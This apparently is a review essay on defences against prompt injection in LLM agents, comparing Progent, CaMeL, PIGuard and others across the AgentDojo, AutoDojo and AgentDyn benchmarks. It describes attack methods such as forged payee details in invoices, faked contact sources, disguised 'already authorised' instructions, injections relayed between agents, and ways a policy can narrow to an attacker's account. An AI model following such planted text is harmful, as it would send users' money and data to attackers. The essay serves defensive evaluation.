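AgentDojo's test cases share only 27 attacker goals. A monitor that compares an account number with the address book receives the requested payment but none of the text that led to it. If ten planted messages ask for money to go to the same unknown account, their different wordings test only the model, because the monitor runs the same check each time.

A success rate near zero may therefore mean only that all the benchmark's goals happen to break the rule. An attacker who knows the rule would choose a goal that doesn't break it, or would attack whatever the rule relies on. In the protocol that Narisetty and colleagues propose, the attacker knows the policy and tries several approaches:

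- optimising text against the whole system, including any model that writes the rules;
- faking a source wherever outsiders can influence the labels, for example by getting the stranger's account saved as a contact;
- persuading the user to approve an exception;
- looking for leaks through errors, delays and refusals.

They leave attacks that use only permitted actions for a later study. The forged invoice for 2,400 euros would be one.

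Testers also have to look for routes that bypass the check. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes one in a group of agents that each use CaMeL. A database agent and a coordinating agent both receive a planted instruction as tool output, and CaMeL treats it as data. But the planner of a downstream email agent reads the instruction directly and sends private information to the attacker. Each agent separates its planner from its own tool results, but the text stops counting as untrusted when one agent passes it to another.

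Besides attack success, the protocol measures how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computing it needs.

### How Progent writes and changes its rules

Progent is the enforcing system with the most published adaptive testing. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, restrict each tool call by its name and arguments. A rule might allow `send_payment` only if the amount is below 300. The system works as follows:

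1. A language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the first set of rules before the agent has read any outside data.
2. Ordinary code checks every call. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the code blocks any call that matches no rule.
3. After each call, a model decides whether the result could require new rules. It makes this decision without seeing the result.
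4. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes a new set of rules.
5. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old ones.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The program applies a new policy P′ automatically if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Any other change needs approval. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an email has fooled the model that proposes the rules. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

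Progent doesn't track provenance, so its rules can limit an argument's value but not its source. This matters when the user's request leaves a value open. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay this month's plumbing invoice. The first policy can't name the account, so it might allow payments to any account. The agent then reads the stranger's email, and the model proposes a policy that allows payments only to the stranger's account. Because this policy is narrower, the program would apply it without asking anyone. The agent could pay the stranger but not the plumber, and monotonic confinement would still hold, because the first policy already allowed the payment to the stranger.

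A developer can prevent this with a fixed rule that forbids payments to any account not on a list. Progent supports such rules and doesn't let generated rules override them. But the protection then comes from the list and whoever maintains it.

### Progent's own results

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, with little loss of utility. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that try to make the agent prefer a different hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

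In that test, the program approved every proposed expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0 per cent result therefore reflects how well the policy model chose its rules, and is little evidence of how well the confinement guarantee holds. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole run, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would see few approval requests.

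They also tried three adaptive attacks on the policy updates, again with automatic approval. These were an instruction to the policy model to allow all tools, a request to permit the tools the attack needed, and an automated search. All three raised the success rate only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues put the range at roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent.

### The reproduction on Qwen2.5-7B

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy model. They used the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, in the hope that the policy model would allow it. These are the average percentages:

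| Setting | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Progent | Adaptive attacks succeeded, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Workspace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks. The result for the adaptive attack is harder to interpret, because the attack was designed to beat the defence but did worse than attacks that ignored it. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the instruction also made it less forceful, so the agent itself was less likely to follow it. They could have tested this by running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, but didn't. The numbers are also small, since the fall from 10.8 to 4.2 per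 cent in Slack is fewer than three of the 40 cases in each run.

On the workspace tasks, the undefended model already resisted every attack, and adding Progent halved the number of tasks completed. Across the study, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their study used a weak model and one hand-written attack, and that it has not been peer reviewed. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of enforcement. They call the result consistent with enforcement being harder to beat than detection, which seems about right.

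### An attacker that searches automatically

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *AutoDojo*. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the attacks over six rounds. In each round, the model received the success rates of earlier texts, generated possible reasons for the failures, and wrote a new text. They didn't disclose which defence the agent used.

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated, stopped every standard attack but let through 28.0 per cent of AutoDojo's. Progent let through 7.7 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent with no defence. DRIFT, which plans the agent's steps in advance but uses a language model to judge instructions during the run, let through 2.6 per cent of standard attacks and 6.4 per cent of AutoDojo's. Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo's search generally worked better against defences with a learned component like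 DRIFT's. They argue that rewording an attack can't defeat CaMeL or their own system, ROPE, as long as the policies are right, because both track where data came from.

In one successful attack on PIGuard, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker's version gave a new payee account in the usual layout and contained no command to the agent, and the agent paid that account. The stranger's email about the plumber's account would work the same way.

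Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside data. Of the 57 tasks they used, 36 name the action but leave a detail such as the account or amount to the data, as the plumber request does. Another four leave the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases where the user had specified everything and 54.2 per cent of those where the action was open. For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate was at most 11 per cent in every group.

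On many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data. This stops the attacker, but presumably also stops the agent from carrying out the items on the to-do list. The open group has only 24 attack cases, so each case changes the group's rate by about four percentage points.

This still isn't the full adaptive test that Narisetty and colleagues describe, because the attacker didn't know the policy. But more knowledge doesn't always help an attacker's search. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its overall success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 per cent. It started writing texts that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent. The adaptive attack on Progent may have failed for the same reason. A low success rate for one adaptive attack could therefore mean either that the defence is strong or that the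 attack is weak.

Ma and colleagues' results for Progent and DRIFT probably understate the risk. To save money, they developed the attacks against versions of these defences that used a cheaper model to write or check the rules, then tested the attacks on versions that used GPT-4o.

### Whether the rule or the separation does the work

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) supports completing the policy before the agent sees the attack. Its system, CoDA, enforces such a policy using diffusion language models, which repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. No adaptive attack succeeded against it. When a language model selected the policy, however, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10 per cent of banking scenarios, but never in the other three settings.

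CaMeL fixes its program in advance and checks a policy before each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with the policy checks switched off. In one category of tests with the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 injections succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

One of CaMeL's failures without policy checks occurred when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner can't read the file, so it wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file specified. No text from the file reached the planner, but an attacker could still choose the agent's actions by writing in the file. A program fixed in advance can therefore still let untrusted data determine the agent's actions if the user asks the agent to follow instructions in that data.

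*The LLMbda Calculus* compares four information-flow systems and finds that each fails to stop much the same few attacks, including a payment whose details come from a document the user told the agent to obey. It treats these attacks as a limit of information-flow defences in general. That seems right for the payment, because the user has given the document's author the authority that the rule was meant to withhold.

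### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo may also make enforcement look more practical than it is. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks, which cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, require this. They take 7.1 steps on average, and the agent has about 33 tools.

Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. An agent that ignores every outside instruction can't finish. These are percentages for three of the models, using AgentDojo's standard attack:

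| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks succeeded | Claude Sonnet 3.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 3.5: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 20.6 | 60.0 | 11.9 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 13.3 | 0 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 1.8 | 11.7 | 1.3 |

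The task columns show results for runs without attacks. CaMeL's zeros for attacks don't measure its security, because the agent couldn't complete any of the user's tasks either. *AgentDyn* attributes the failure to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't respond to an unexpected login page.

Progent can change its rules, but with so many tools its policy model often assigned the wrong permissions. These mistakes built up over a long task until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. Ma and colleagues found the same problem with other models. Progent reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed less than 7 per cent of tasks because of it.

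The comparison puts enforcing systems at a disadvantage in one respect. The agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so the researchers instructed them to finish every task without asking. This removed the approvals that enforcing systems rely on for tasks like these. With a user available, the agents would probably have completed more tasks but prompted the user many times.

Missing policies may be a second cause of CaMeL's score of zero. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it would need extensive policies written for each setting. Either a missing policy or a planner that can't adapt could produce that score, but the two would need different remedies.

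Detectors also performed badly, as PIGuard's row shows, because they removed helpful instructions along with harmful ones. Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore planted instructions, had the best balance, completing 55.0 per cent of tasks and letting through 9.0 per cent of attacks. Adaptive attackers have already broken that model on AgentDojo, so its 9.0 per cent is probably the figure in the comparison least likely to hold up.

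ROPE may be more encouraging for enforcement. Much like PACT, it checks the origin of each sensitive argument, and it was the only defence in Ma and colleagues' tests that resisted AgentDyn's standard attacks without a large loss of utility. But several of ROPE's designers also ran these tests, so an independent trial would provide stronger evidence.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues cite their results with OpenAI's o3, where CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, or about three times as many of each per completed task.

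CaMeL lost more utility in other tests. Tallam and Miller quote an older completion rate of 67 per cent for CaMeL. It completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent in Fan and colleagues' tests of PACT. Among the ten defences in *AutoDojo*, CaMeL was the most effective overall but lost the most utility on four of the five models. CaMeL probably depends more than most defences on a strong model, because its planner has to write a correct program for the whole task before it sees any data.

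It can also be slow. Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails with the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds, at one to two seconds per call. This assumes the calls run one after another, and newer models may be faster. Keeping the policies up to date could be a more lasting problem. Every tool needs its own policy function, and a large organisation may have hundreds of tools and different people writing overlapping or inconsistent rules for them.

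### What people actually use

Adding a monitor to an existing agent is fairly easy. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, with only small code changes. They also built a proxy, a separate program that sits between an agent and its tools, so a user can add Progent to a finished product without altering it. Attack success fell to around 1 per cent in all these tests. However, the proxy can't check tools built into the agent, such as a payment function inside the product. The researchers ran these experiments themselves, so the results don't show that either toolkit's developers have adopted Progent.

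Installing these systems is largely a solved problem, but Progent completed at most a quarter of its tasks on AgentDyn, and a system with that completion rate is hard to call deployable. Narisetty and colleagues conclude more broadly that deployment is largely solved and that the open question is how well these systems withstand attack.

Microsoft's reported use of FIDES is the clearest example of source labels in a company's products. The large laboratories' coding agents restrict actions by other means, such as Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's auto mode. A sandbox does enforce limits on what a command can reach, but those limits don't depend on what text prompted the command. If the agent has permission to make payments, a sandbox alone treats an account number from a stranger the same as one from the user's address book.
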